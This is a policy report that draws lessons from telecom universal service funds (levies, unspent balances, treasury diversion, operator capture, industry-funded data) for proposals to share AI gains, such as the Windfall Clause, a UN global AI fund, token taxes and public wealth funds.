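# Lessons from Telecom Universal Service Funds for Sharing the Gains from AI

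## How universal service funds work and who has studied them

A universal service fund is a public fund that pays for telephone or internet service where companies could not provide it profitably. Governments usually finance it through a levy, a compulsory payment that the law reserves for a stated purpose, which telecom companies usually pay as a percentage of their revenue. India, Brazil, Colombia, Pakistan and the United States all run such funds, and at least 51 of Africa's 54 countries have one or are setting one up. Specialists distinguish universal service, a connection for each household, from universal access, a connection that a community shares, such as a village payphone. A fund can pursue either aim, but poorer countries have mostly had to start with universal access.

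In many proposals for sharing the gains from AI, companies that profit pay in, somebody holds the money, and somebody decides how to spend it on people who would otherwise gain little. Governments in dozens of countries have handled telecom money this way for about three decades, so there is a long record of what goes wrong. The people who compiled that record were writing about phones, so the comparison with AI is an inference from their work.

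Governments turned to universal service funds when competition ended the old way of paying for unprofitable phone service. For most of the twentieth century a single company, often owned by the state, ran the telephones in most countries. It could serve a remote village at a loss and recover the money from overpriced long-distance calls. Competition ends that arrangement because rivals undercut the overpriced calls. Prices then move toward costs, so monthly rental and local calls become more expensive and long-distance calls become cheaper. *Telecommunications and Information Services for the Poor*, a World Bank discussion paper (Navas-Sabater, Dymond and Juntunen 2002), reports that in Peru after liberalisation a basic package of line rental and calls cost about $300 a year, which the poor could not pay. Governments could still write service obligations into licences, or make new entrants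 compensate the old monopoly for its unprofitable lines. A fund instead spread the cost over all the competitors and let any of them bid to do the work.

### What the market will reach

Navas-Sabater and colleagues gave the funds their standard justification. They argued that people confuse two separate gaps, though their paper is often remembered for one phrase, "the access gap".

Gaps in telecom access can be shown on a chart with poverty on one axis and geographic isolation on the other. The network that companies already run or plan to build lies near the origin, among well-off people in cities. Around it is a larger area that companies would serve profitably if the government allowed competition, privatised the old monopoly and set up an independent regulator. The part of this area outside the existing and planned network is the market efficiency gap, and closing it takes no direct public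 investment. The area's outer edge is the affordability frontier, beyond which people cannot pay enough to cover the cost of serving them, however well the market works. The region beyond the frontier is the access gap proper, the only part of the problem that calls for subsidy.

To locate the frontier, the authors used a rule of thumb that households spend about 2 per cent of their income on telecommunications. By this rule, a household cannot afford a private line if 2 per cent of its income is less than the price of a basic package. In Peru about 30 per cent of homes had a phone, and the authors doubted that the figure would pass 40 per cent soon. In Nepal about one urban household in ten had a telephone, compared with about one rural household in a thousand.

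For the area beyond the frontier, the authors recommended "smart subsidies", the smallest payments that will do the job, aimed at places a company can eventually serve at a profit. They also warned that subsidising too eagerly can pre-empt a company that would have come anyway. If a government draws the frontier too close in, it pays for service the market would have supplied, while drawing it too far out leaves people waiting years for service the market will not provide.

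*Universal service funds in Africa*, written in 2023 by Okeleke, Kalvin Bahia and Sayali Borole for the GSMA, the trade body of the world's mobile operators, uses a recent version of the model to estimate the subsidy needed. It divides a country's population into four groups: people companies will cover under present conditions, people they would cover if governments cut sector-specific taxes and made it easier for operators to share equipment, people who need a public subsidy, and people for whom mobile masts cost so much that another technology may suit them better. To estimate the subsidy, the paper models the cost of building and running the extra sites in six African countries over eight years, to 2030, and subtracts the expected revenue. Its estimates add up to about $1.9 billion without the policy reforms and about $1.7 billion with them, with more than half of either total for the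 Democratic Republic of Congo.

The GSMA, a trade body whose members would welcome lower taxes, estimates that those reforms would remove only about a tenth of the need for subsidy. Demand matters much more. If 40 per cent of people in uncovered areas took up mobile broadband, companies could profitably cover between 94 and 99 per cent of the population in each of the six countries, but take-up is below 10 per cent in many of their rural areas.

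The cost per person also rises steeply as coverage approaches the whole population. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, extending basic coverage from 75 to 76 per cent of the population costs just over $7 for each person newly covered. The cost is almost $200 at 90 per cent and more than $600 at 95 per cent. Going from 75 to 80 per cent takes about 150 new sites, while going from 90 to 95 per cent takes about 5,700. Covering everyone is therefore unaffordable, and a fund needs some rule for where to stop.

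The same team separates two groups of people who are offline. Those in the coverage gap have no mobile broadband network where they live. Those in the usage gap have a network but do not use it, because smartphones cost too much, they lack the skills, they find little online that is relevant to them, or they worry about safety. At the end of 2022 the coverage gap included 13 per cent of Africans, nearly 200 million people, down from 56 per cent ten years earlier. The usage gap included more than 800 million. The coverage gap is 30 per cent or more in Burkina Faso and 1 per cent or less in Morocco. Funds that lawmakers designed to put up masts therefore address much the smaller problem, at least in Africa. The 2002 model, which treated access mainly as a matter of reach and price, did not predict how large the usage gap would become.

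### One dollar on its way through a fund

A mobile company that takes in $50 in a country with a 2 per cent levy owes the fund $1. An act of parliament or a decree sets the rate, which in Africa ranges from 0.2 per cent of revenue in South Africa to 3.5 per cent in Chad. The law usually lets companies deduct some items, such as value-added tax, before calculating what they owe. Some countries charge a flat fee or include the levy in the licence fee. A company that pays on forecast revenue settles the difference after its accounts are audited.

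A unit inside the telecom regulator manages the fund in about 70 per cent of the African countries where Okeleke's team got an answer. A separate agency does so in 18 per cent and a government ministry in 8 per cent. The rest split the job between institutions. In Senegal, the treasury collects and holds the money, and a unit under the communications ministry pays it out. In Cameroon, the regulator collects the money, the central bank holds it, and the ministry for posts and telecommunications has to authorise each payment. Money can get stuck at each of these handovers.

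The next step is choosing a project. Of 34 countries that described their method, 15 relied mainly on directives, in which the regulator or ministry decides. Twelve used competitive bidding, including the minimum-subsidy auction, in which the authority defines a service and the company that asks for the smallest subsidy to deliver it wins. In five, operators request subsidies to build in rural areas. One country carries out projects through the fund's own staff. Morocco offers "pay or play", under which a company may deliver an approved project itself and pay only whatever part of its 2 per cent it has not spent, in which case much of the dollar never enters the fund.

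If our dollar goes to an auction winner, the company uses it to put up a mast. A careful fund pays in instalments, as Chile does when the company completes each phase. The mast then needs power, maintenance and often guards in a place with few customers, but fund rules have historically covered only the cost of building. About two thirds of the African countries also let bodies other than operators draw on the fund, including schools, hospitals and the police. Nearly all of the 34 countries allow spending on 3G and 4G networks. Twenty allow subsidies for devices and 29 allow digital skills programmes, which are the uses relevant to the usage gap.

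In the last step, a person makes a call or opens a web page. Only this step counts as a result, and it depends on things the mast does not supply, above all a handset and money for data.

### Three ways to fail

Most of what goes wrong on this path falls under three headings.

Unspent levies are money that companies have paid into a fund and the fund has not paid out. The usual measure is the disbursement rate, the share of the money collected in a period that the fund pays out for its purpose. A fund that collects $100 million in a year and pays $40 million to projects has a rate of 40 per cent. A single year's rate can mislead. A healthy young fund will have a low rate because masts take time to build, and an old fund that is spending its savings can have a rate above 100 per cent.

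Treasury diversion happens when a government's finance authorities keep a fund's money, freeze it, borrow it or spend it on something else. It matters because the law earmarks the revenue from a universal service levy for a single purpose, and companies and citizens accepted the charge on that basis. Some cases are borderline. Indonesia's finance ministry took no money from the country's fund, but it kept the money from its intended purpose by insisting that the fund could only buy goods and services and could not pay subsidies, as such funds ordinarily do.

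Operator capture means that companies which pay into a fund, or receive money from it, steer its rules or spending to their own advantage. It is the hardest of the three to establish, because there are good reasons to involve the companies, which know where their masts are and what the next one would cost. Ghana gives mobile operators seats on the board of its fund, and the GSMA holds this up as good practice. Board seats give operators an opportunity for capture, but proving it would require a decision that benefited the companies and left users worse off.

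The three are hard to tell apart from the outside. A balance that the treasury has frozen looks the same in the accounts as one that a slow administrator has failed to spend. A company that wants a smaller levy has reason to cite either one as proof that the fund does not work, so it matters a lot who compiled the figures.

### Who did the counting

Most of the figures in circulation come from the industry that pays the levies. The GSMA's *Survey of Universal Service Funds* (2013) covered 64 funds and is the source of the widely repeated estimate that more than $11 billion lay unspent. The consultancy Ladcomm Corporation prepared both that survey and the GSMA's *Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014), which looked more closely at 23 funds. Between the two reports, in September 2013, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for the sector, published *Universal service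 funds and digital inclusion for all* (Dorward 2013), which covered 69 funds.

The industry body's count is close to the UN agency's, so readers will naturally take one as confirming the other.

| | GSMA, April 2013 | Dorward for the ITU, September 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Funds covered | 64 | 69 |
| Inactive | 17 (27%) | 18 (26%) |
| Low or limited activity | 12 (19%) | 13 (19%) |
| Moderate or high activity | 35 (55%) | 38 (55%) |

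The two global counts are close because they share data. According to the 2014 study, its team drew on both global reports and "used raw data collected for the reports". The study reproduces the ITU's totals for 69 funds category by category. The two counts are best read as one survey, with five countries added over the summer.

The ITU study's author, Lynne Dorward, had also worked for the industry. ITU's *Ms Lynne Dorward* (2009), a conference biography, lists her as chief regulatory officer of Zain, a mobile group with 24 operating companies in the Middle East and Africa. The shared data do not establish that she worked for Ladcomm. Her industry work is one more reason not to treat the ITU's count as an outside check, though a past job does not discredit a study, and few people know these funds well without having worked for a regulator or an operator.

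Ladcomm acknowledged the limits of its figures. Few funds published accounts, and many administrators would not talk about money, so the consultants had to estimate the sums. Some operators reported confidentially what they had paid, and Ladcomm scaled those amounts by market share to estimate what their rivals had paid. Elsewhere it multiplied published revenue by the levy rate, searched newspapers, spoke to officials off the record, or used earlier estimates, including the ITU's.

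These methods estimate a fund's income better than its spending. Anyone who knows a company's revenue and the levy rate can estimate its contribution, but no formula yields what a fund has paid to builders. Ladcomm noted that reports on single projects often showed that money had gone out without showing how much, which would tend to make balances look larger than they were. In Africa, however, Ladcomm suspected that poor reporting hid part of the unspent money. Without audited accounts, nobody can tell whether the totals are too high or too low.

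The activity classes also have problems. GSMA's 2013 survey sorts funds by how many times each had used its money: fewer than five is limited activity, six to 15 moderate, and more than 15 active. This ignores the size of projects, so a fund with twenty payphone schemes outranks one that has paid for a single national cable. The 64 funds include Ukraine's, which the government was still creating, and Bangladesh's, about which Ladcomm knew only that it existed, so some "inactive" funds may be new rather than failed. Ladcomm also estimated that more than a third of the funds had paid out none of the levies they had collected. That is at least 22 funds, but only 17 count as inactive, so at least five funds with some recorded activity had apparently spent none of their levies. The classes are good enough to show that dormancy was common, but not to support finer comparisons.

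GSMA and Dorward give different advice. GSMA's survey concludes that the funds "do not appear to be the most appropriate mechanism" for universal service. GSMA's African study goes further and recommends closing completely inactive funds and returning the money to the operators who paid. Where that is not feasible, it recommends cutting the levy and phasing the fund out. Its third recommendation is to repair the funds, followed by a general suggestion to try other methods. Dorward reviewed the same record, including levies that bore no relation to need and disputes with finance ministries, and advised governments to reform and improve their funds.

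Since the data were the same, the difference most likely comes from the client. The GSMA had asked how well the funds performed, while the ITU had asked how to improve them. The GSMA represents the companies that pay into the funds. The ITU answers mainly to governments, which run the funds and would have to admit failure if they closed them. GSMA's *Currently 11 Billion USD is Languishing Unused in Universal Service Funds*, a press statement, called on governments to reassess the levies and recommended market-based alternatives. LIRNEasia's *GSMA demands stop collecting USF* (2013), a post by an Asian telecom policy think tank, reported that the GSMA had demanded that governments suspend collection immediately. A year later, the GSMA released the African study as part of a campaign against taxes specific to mobile companies.

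The interest also shows in the choice of cases. Ladcomm left Canada and the United States out of its discussion of whether funds meet their coverage targets because it judged that market forces had basically achieved universal coverage there, although the United States has one of the largest universal service funds in the world. One of the alternatives Ladcomm preferred is Finland's broadband plan, in which companies compete for rural projects and the state, municipalities and the European Union pay up to two thirds of the cost. This is also a universal service subsidy, but different taxpayers fund it. It may well be a better design, but it is poor evidence that subsidy was the mistake.

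None of this makes the GSMA's central finding wrong. Dormant funds were common, governments published little, and the ITU's own author did not dispute the finding. Ladcomm also reported that more than half of the funds showed moderate or high activity, and it singled out Colombia's for good administration. These findings deserve some extra weight because they went against its client's interest.

The World Bank lends to governments and advises them on telecom reform, though it neither pays the levy nor runs the funds. The 2002 paper recommends a larger role for the Bank in universal access. A Finnish trust fund paid a consulting firm, Omnitele, to do the underlying research and draft large parts of the text, and one of the three authors, Andrew Dymond, ran a telecom consultancy. The paper's enthusiasm for funds rested on early successes in a few countries, including Peru and Guatemala, and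 it acknowledges that most projects were too recent to judge. It is a strong source on the reasoning behind the funds but offers weak evidence of their results. The Bank has since worked with the industry, publishing a joint study with the GSMA in 2022, *Using Geospatial Analysis to Overhaul Connectivity Policies*, on mapping where coverage could expand.

The GSMA's 2023 survey, by Okeleke's team, is the most recent broad source. The African Telecommunications Union, a regional body of governments, collaborated on it. Fund authorities, ministries and companies responded from 40 countries, 37 of which already had a fund. By then the GSMA had softened its position on the funds. It asked governments to reform or discontinue them, and spent most of the report on reform. No authority in the survey planned to scrap contributions.

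When asked whether anyone monitored what the money achieved, 78 per cent of authorities said yes, compared with 11 per cent of companies in the same countries. Okeleke suggests that the authorities described what the law requires, while the companies described what they saw happen. That is plausible, though each side also gave the answer that suited it. The team adds that nobody has comprehensively studied a fund's overall impact in any African country.

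The evidence from outside this circle is regional. The Alliance for Affordable Internet's *Universal Service and Access Funds in Latin America & the Caribbean* (2021) draws on interviews with officials, academics, civil society groups and companies, and it tracks what individual funds took in and paid out each year in countries such as Jamaica and the Dominican Republic. Claims about unspent or diverted money that rest on sources like this one, or on a government's own auditors, are better supported than the global totals.

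## The proposals for sharing the gains from AI

A telecom company that owes money to a universal service fund knows the rate, the revenue the rate applies to and the agency that will collect the payment. The proposals for sharing the gains from AI are less settled, and some are only sketches, but the same questions apply to them: who pays, what the payment is based on, when payments start, who holds the money and who receives it.

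Such schemes are generally called benefit sharing, which means the deliberate transfer of money, AI access or AI resources to people or countries that would otherwise gain little. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, classify benefit sharing by what is transferred. A country can receive resources, such as chips or trained engineers, and build its own systems. It can also receive access to systems that somebody else built, or money. A universal service fund collects money and uses it to provide access, and some of the AI proposals would do much the same.

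### The Windfall Clause

The most fully developed design is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues set out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company that signs it promises, perhaps decades ahead, to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* suggests a rough threshold for a windfall of annual profits equal to 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The promise would be a contract with a "distributor", which would receive the money and pass it on.

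Timing matters most, because a company gives up little by promising part of a windfall it doubts it will earn, but has a strong reason to refuse once it expects the money.

"The Windfall Clause" offers a schedule of rates as a proof of concept. A signatory company owes nothing on the part of its profit below 0.1 per cent of gross world product. It owes 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on any profit above 10 per cent. As with income tax, each rate applies only to its own part, so an extra dollar of profit never leaves the company worse off.

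If the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, roughly its present size, the schedule gives the following results for three levels of pre-tax profit.

| Annual profit | Share of gross world product | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.83% | $8.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |

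The company in the last row pays nothing on its first $120 billion of profit, $10.8 billion on the next $1,080 billion, and $240 billion on the remaining $1,200 billion. Nearly all the money comes from the profit charged at 20 per cent, so the clause raises very little until a company's profit passes 1 per cent of gross world product. Below that point, a telecom-style levy of 2 per cent of revenue would take more from every company. A company that keeps 40 per cent of its revenue as profit would pay 5 per cent of its profit under such a levy, and would not pay that much under the Windfall Clause until its profit passed about $1.5 trillion.

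In 2020 *The Windfall Clause* identified one company above the 0.1 per cent line, the state oil company Saudi Aramco, but a page later it contradicted this by stating that no company yet earned enough to owe anything. It put Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, at about 0.06 per cent. Apple has since crossed the line, with a profit before tax of about $133 billion for the year to September 2025, according to its accounts. It would have owed roughly $130 million on that profit. Apple makes most of its money from phones, but the schedule counts all of a signatory's profit, whatever its source. The 20 per cent rate would begin at $1.2 trillion, about nine times what Apple earned.

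"The Windfall Clause" favors small early payments because a company that has paid for years will find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound, and because the distributor can learn its job while the sums are small. It also considers other bases for the payments, such as market value. A company finds it harder to push down its market value than its reported profit, but a clause based on market value could oblige it to pay in a year when it made no profit. Companies might dodge a profit-based payment, for instance by booking the profit in a subsidiary, so the proposal would bind the whole corporate group.

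### Can directors lawfully sign it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an American company can lawfully promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though its directors have to act in its best interests. They rely mainly on the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts seldom second-guess directors' business decisions, and they accept that a gift can serve a company by earning it goodwill. But they expect a gift to be reasonable in size, and as a guide they look to the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income.

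In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the one Delaware case on the size of corporate gifts, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum was 7 per cent of the company's net income or more than 15 per cent. The court approved the gift without settling the figure. In a talk on the project, O'Keefe counted seven cases in which shareholders had challenged corporate giving, and the companies won all of them.

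The payment on a profit of $2.4 trillion would already exceed the 10 per cent guide. The authors reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, which is the sum that might fall due multiplied by the chance that it will. They compare the promise to share options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options. He made more than $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

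*The Windfall Clause* estimates the expected cost for a hypothetical company that, in 2019, has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year for ever. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1 per cent chance of owing them costs about $650 million. The paper compares this with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year (both figures in 2010 dollars). This compares the whole cost of an endless promise with one year of giving, so it makes the clause look more expensive than it is.

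The cost is low only while the windfall is remote. By the same method, a company that in 2026 saw a 10 per cent chance of owing the same sums from 2036 would face an expected cost of about $170 billion, which no director could present as ordinary philanthropy. The legal argument therefore weakens as a windfall comes closer, and so does the company's willingness to sign, which the proposal acknowledges by calling the project time-sensitive.

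### Why a company would sign, and where the money would go

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill among customers, staff and governments, including some protection from expropriation. They found a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where Union Minière du Haut-Katanga had made huge profits on uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946 the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

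The better argument for the windfall clause is that signing it might cost a company nothing extra. If AI caused mass unemployment while a few companies grew enormously rich, governments would come under pressure to tax those companies heavily or seize them anyway. But if the clause only replaces a tax, it raises little new money, and its advantage is that it sends the money to people outside the country that would have collected the tax.

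The plan for spending the money is much less developed than the schedule. The proposal leaves open whether the money should be divided equally among countries, divided by population, or given first to the poorest. It calls for distribution that is effective, accountable and legitimate. To make the distribution acceptable to the companies as well, it suggests giving signatories some influence over how the distributor spends the money. An appendix sketches three possible distributors: the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, the Windfall Trust and the AI for Good Fund.

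### A model of who would join

Goodwill may be too weak a motive for companies in fierce competition to share their gains from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether the danger of that competition could be a stronger one.

They extended an older model of a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each company is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would leave every company with nothing. How much the losers get depends on "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, losing to a rival is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

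If the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety until it is only just ahead. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If a safe win is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the loser's is 0.25.

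If both companies have pledged part of the prize to good causes, the winner keeps less and the loser sees some of the prize go to purposes it also values, so each has less reason to cut corners. The size of the effect depends on how much the companies dislike the causes, on the same scale, where 0 means that donated money is as good as the winner's own and 1 means that it is as bad as a disaster. In the example above, with this dislike at 0.3, a pledge of 59 per cent of the prize is just enough to make the leader choose full safety. The leader can then expect 0.82 and the loser 0.62, both more than before, and the risk of disaster is gone.

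In the standard case of two companies, both gain by pledging the entire prize as long as the dislike is no more than about 0.4. More rivals, closer rivals or greater enmity make a race more dangerous, and companies will then accept causes they like less. Bova and colleagues also found that companies usually would not want to back out once they learned who was ahead.

The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway. This company gains nothing from the pledge and loses part of its prize, yet it probably has the best chance of a windfall. The result also assumes that the winner actually pays, and the paper suggests that the pledge should bind only if every competitor signs.

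The pledges in the model are also much larger than the payments in the 2020 schedule, which takes about a tenth of a firm's profit when that profit equals 2 per cent of gross world product. In the worked example, a pledge of a tenth raises the leader's safety only from 0.50 to 0.54, so the model supports a much stronger clause than any drafted so far.

Companies join more readily the less they dislike the causes, so whoever runs the distributor can collect signatures most easily by letting them choose the causes. Telecom regulators would recognise this as an opening for operator capture.

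### The UN's global fund for AI

The Windfall Clause would apply only if AI produced a fortune, which may never happen, whereas a United Nations advisory group has asked for a modest sum now. The UN formed the group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, in October 2023, and its members serve in a personal capacity. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group's report, recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning to ensure a minimum of computing power, data and skills in every country.

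Governments then asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing options" to fund it, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the request. The request therefore ruled out a compulsory levy from the start.

Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where expertise is minimal and electricity and internet connections are unreliable, to tier 4, where companies build the most advanced models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0, using $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country has a national strategy, some basic computing capacity and a small pool of specialists. If all 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable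 shared the money equally, each would get about $11 million to $33 million.

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. An administrative agent would run the fund under a steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other parties, and independent panels would assess the projects. Guterres suggests tying grants to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, which is good evidence that an international pool of voluntary money can spend what it collects. The AI fund would close once it had met its goals. Such a provision would have spared many telecom companies from paying into dormant funds.

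Guterres's proposal is weaker on financial reporting. It would make contributions and decisions public but report the fund's spending only as a total. Consultants found spending the hardest figure to reconstruct for universal service funds, and a total would not show which countries or projects had received the money.

One of Guterres's ideas for raising money is for a group of large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. He cites universal service funds as an inspiration, along with the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. He does not mention that universal service funds have a record of leaving money unspent.

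Both precedents are compulsory: the law requires telecom levies, and countries such as France impose the ticket charge as a tax. The proposed rate is also much lower than telecom levies. Its maximum of 0.05 per cent is a quarter of South Africa's 0.2 per cent telecom levy, the lowest in Africa. Raising $3 billion at 0.05 per cent would require $6 trillion of transactions on the platforms. Unitaid's ticket charge has raised about $130 million a year, a pace at which raising $1 billion would take more than seven years.

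Companies could also contribute in kind. Guterres proposes a matching service through which they would offer computing credits or training, at cost or below market rates, to countries that ask for them, in return for access to new markets and talent. A donor and a recipient may value such contributions very differently.

Progress on the fund has been slow since the financing report. In a later speech, published by the United Nations, Guterres promised to begin consultations soon on setting it up. UN News (2026) reported that at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he named a target of $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), so its design was still unfinished a year after the financing report.

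In November 2026, a summit on AI safety in Barbados called for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to set up shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These pools would share the benefits of AI by sharing resources, and they could go ahead without a global fund.

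allAfrica (2026) reports that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the fund will need a new advocate. American support may also be hard to win. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, telling the Security Council in September that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios was speaking about AI risk, and a fund that pays for computers and training is a milder measure than a global regulator. But a government wary of global AI governance may not be eager to pay for such a fund.

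### Taxes, trusts and public wealth funds

A government that wanted money sooner could tax the use of AI. AI companies meter much of their service in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token tax could take a percentage of the price or a fixed amount per token. The percentage version closely resembles a universal service levy because a company owes it from its first sale, even if it makes no profit, and will probably pass much of the cost to customers.

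A fixed charge per token becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A charge of ten cents per million tokens is 1 per cent of the price when a million tokens sell for $10, and 10 per cent when they sell for $1. Each company also decides how to divide text into tokens, so a fixed charge would reward those that use fewer, longer tokens.

The choice between a token tax and the Windfall Clause depends partly on who ends up with the gains. If many companies compete and prices fall, users get most of the benefit, no company earns a windfall, and the clause raises almost nothing. A token tax would still raise money, but out of users' gains. If one company dominates and can charge what it likes, most of the gains become profit, and a clause with a 20 per cent rate captures much more of them than a small token tax.

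O'Keefe objects to taxes in general because governments spend the money mainly on their own voters, and adds that charities tend to spend more effectively. The claim about charities is debatable, but governments' preference for their own voters is a serious problem for any worldwide scheme. Only a few countries are home to the leading AI companies, so other countries would depend on what those few chose to share. A tax on AI use could spread revenue more widely, because any country with users could collect it, provided it can make foreign sellers pay.

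A public wealth fund gives the state a share of ownership, so that it earns money when companies do. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a variant of the Windfall Clause that would give a nonprofit body a similar stake. A company would agree in advance to issue new shares to that body if the company's profits or market value passed a set level. If a company with 900 million shares issued another 100 million, the new holder would own a tenth of it and receive a tenth of all later dividends. Existing shareholders would bear the cost because their stakes would shrink, and the company would not need to raise any cash.

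State funds of this kind already manage money on the scale envisioned in the Windfall Clause. By one estimate, they held well over $8 trillion worldwide in 2020, including more than $1 trillion in Norway's oil fund. However, each fund belongs to a single country, and they mostly invest income from natural resources or trade surpluses.

A wealth fund also needs a different test from a universal service fund. It is meant to hold money, so a large balance is not a sign of failure and the disbursement rate reveals little about how well it is run. It should be judged by its payout rule, a formula fixed in advance that sets how much the fund pays out, when and to whom. If a $100 billion fund has a rule of paying out 3 per cent a year, anybody can check whether it paid out $3 billion. Without such a rule, it is hard to tell whether a fund is saving money on purpose or failing to spend it.

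A trust settles only who holds the money. Trustees legally own the assets but must use them for the beneficiaries, who can generally go to court if they do not. This would suit two of the safeguards that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for a distributor: enforceable duties on decision-makers and a right for individuals to challenge them. A trust has no income of its own, so a clause, a tax or gifts would have to fund it. It would also have billions of potential claimants, far more than ordinary trust law is designed to handle.

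The table sets the main designs beside a universal service fund.

| Design | Who pays | On what base | When payment starts | Who holds the money | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal service fund | Telecom companies, by law | Usually revenue | When the levy takes effect | Regulator, separate agency, ministry or treasury | Mainly companies that build networks |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Total profit relative to gross world product | Above 0.1% of gross world product, steeply above 1% | A distributor, possibly a trust | Undecided, in principle people everywhere |
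| UN global fund for AI | Governments and philanthropies, perhaps technology platforms | Gifts, perhaps 0.01–0.05% of transactions | When donors give | An administrative agent under a steering committee | Countries with the least AI capacity |
| Token tax | AI companies, by law, and through prices their customers | Tokens used or their price | With the first sale | The treasury, unless the law earmarks the money | Whatever the budget or the earmark covers |
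| Public wealth fund | Shareholders whose stakes shrink, or taxpayers who buy the shares | A share of ownership | When companies pay dividends or the fund sells shares | A state investment fund | Usually citizens of that state, under a payout rule |

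## Setting and collecting the contribution

The amount a levy raises depends on its rate and its base, the quantity it is charged on. For most universal service funds, the base is revenue less some exclusions. African laws often exclude handset sales and interconnection fees as well as value-added tax, according to Okeleke's team. Operators pay each other interconnection fees for completing their customers' calls. If a customer pays 10 cents for a call and the operator pays 3 cents of that to another network, a levy on both companies' full revenue would apply to 13 cents for a 10-cent call.

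A government that wanted to defend its rate could derive it from the work the fund has to do.

### From need to rate

The calculation is a single division:

*Rate = subsidy needed per year ÷ assessable revenue per year*

Assessable revenue is the companies' revenue after the exclusions. Okeleke's team estimated that Zambia would need $57 million in subsidies over eight years, or about $7.1 million a year, to bring mobile broadband to 99 per cent of its people. If, for illustration, Zambian operators had assessable revenue of $500 million a year, the contribution rate would be 1.4 per cent. It would be 2.4 per cent with revenue of $300 million and 0.9 per cent with $800 million. The estimate covers only masts, so a fund that also subsidised phones or training would need a higher rate.

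The Democratic Republic of Congo needs $963 million over the same eight years, or $120 million a year. Even at 3.5 per cent, the highest rate in Africa, that would take $3.4 billion of assessable revenue, about $34 for each of roughly 100 million people. As a rule of thumb, households spend 2 per cent of their income on telecommunications, so the average income would have to be about $1,700 a year. It is well under $1,000. The formula therefore gives a usable answer where the gap is small and customers can pay, but not where the need is greatest.

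African operators paid at least $1.5 billion into their universal service funds between 2018 and 2022, or about $300 million a year. Each government collects and keeps its own levy, but if the money were pooled, it would exceed the total of about $234 million a year needed by the six countries that Okeleke's team modelled, which were chosen from those with the largest coverage gaps.

Few governments seem to have used an estimate of need to set their levy rates. Ten years after Dorward complained about this, Okeleke's team was still urging authorities to base their rates on evidence. Morocco charges 2 per cent and South Africa 0.2 per cent, although both have a coverage gap of 1 per cent or less. This comparison alone proves little, since Morocco's levy may have helped to close its gap.

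Stronger evidence comes from the World Bank's *Taxes and Parafiscal Fees on Digital Infrastructure Services in Africa* (2024), by Hannelore Niesten and Tania Begazo Gomez, which compares laws and policies in more than 20 countries. Parafiscal fees are charges, such as universal service levies, that public bodies collect for a particular purpose outside the ordinary tax system. The report found that these fees were out of proportion to the cost of the service they paid for, or that governments did not use them to pursue any goal for the sector. Governments also imposed taxes on telecoms that other industries did not pay, some of them regressive, taking a larger share of income from the poor. The finding covers telecom fees in general, so it does not show which universal service levies were badly set.

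The levy is one of several taxes and fees that operators pay. *The tax burden on mobile network operators in Africa* estimates their combined effect on a hypothetical typical operator in 25 countries. They would take 33 per cent of its profit in Ethiopia and 118 per cent in Niger. If a company's profit is 10 per cent of its revenue, a levy of 2 per cent of revenue alone takes a fifth of that profit.

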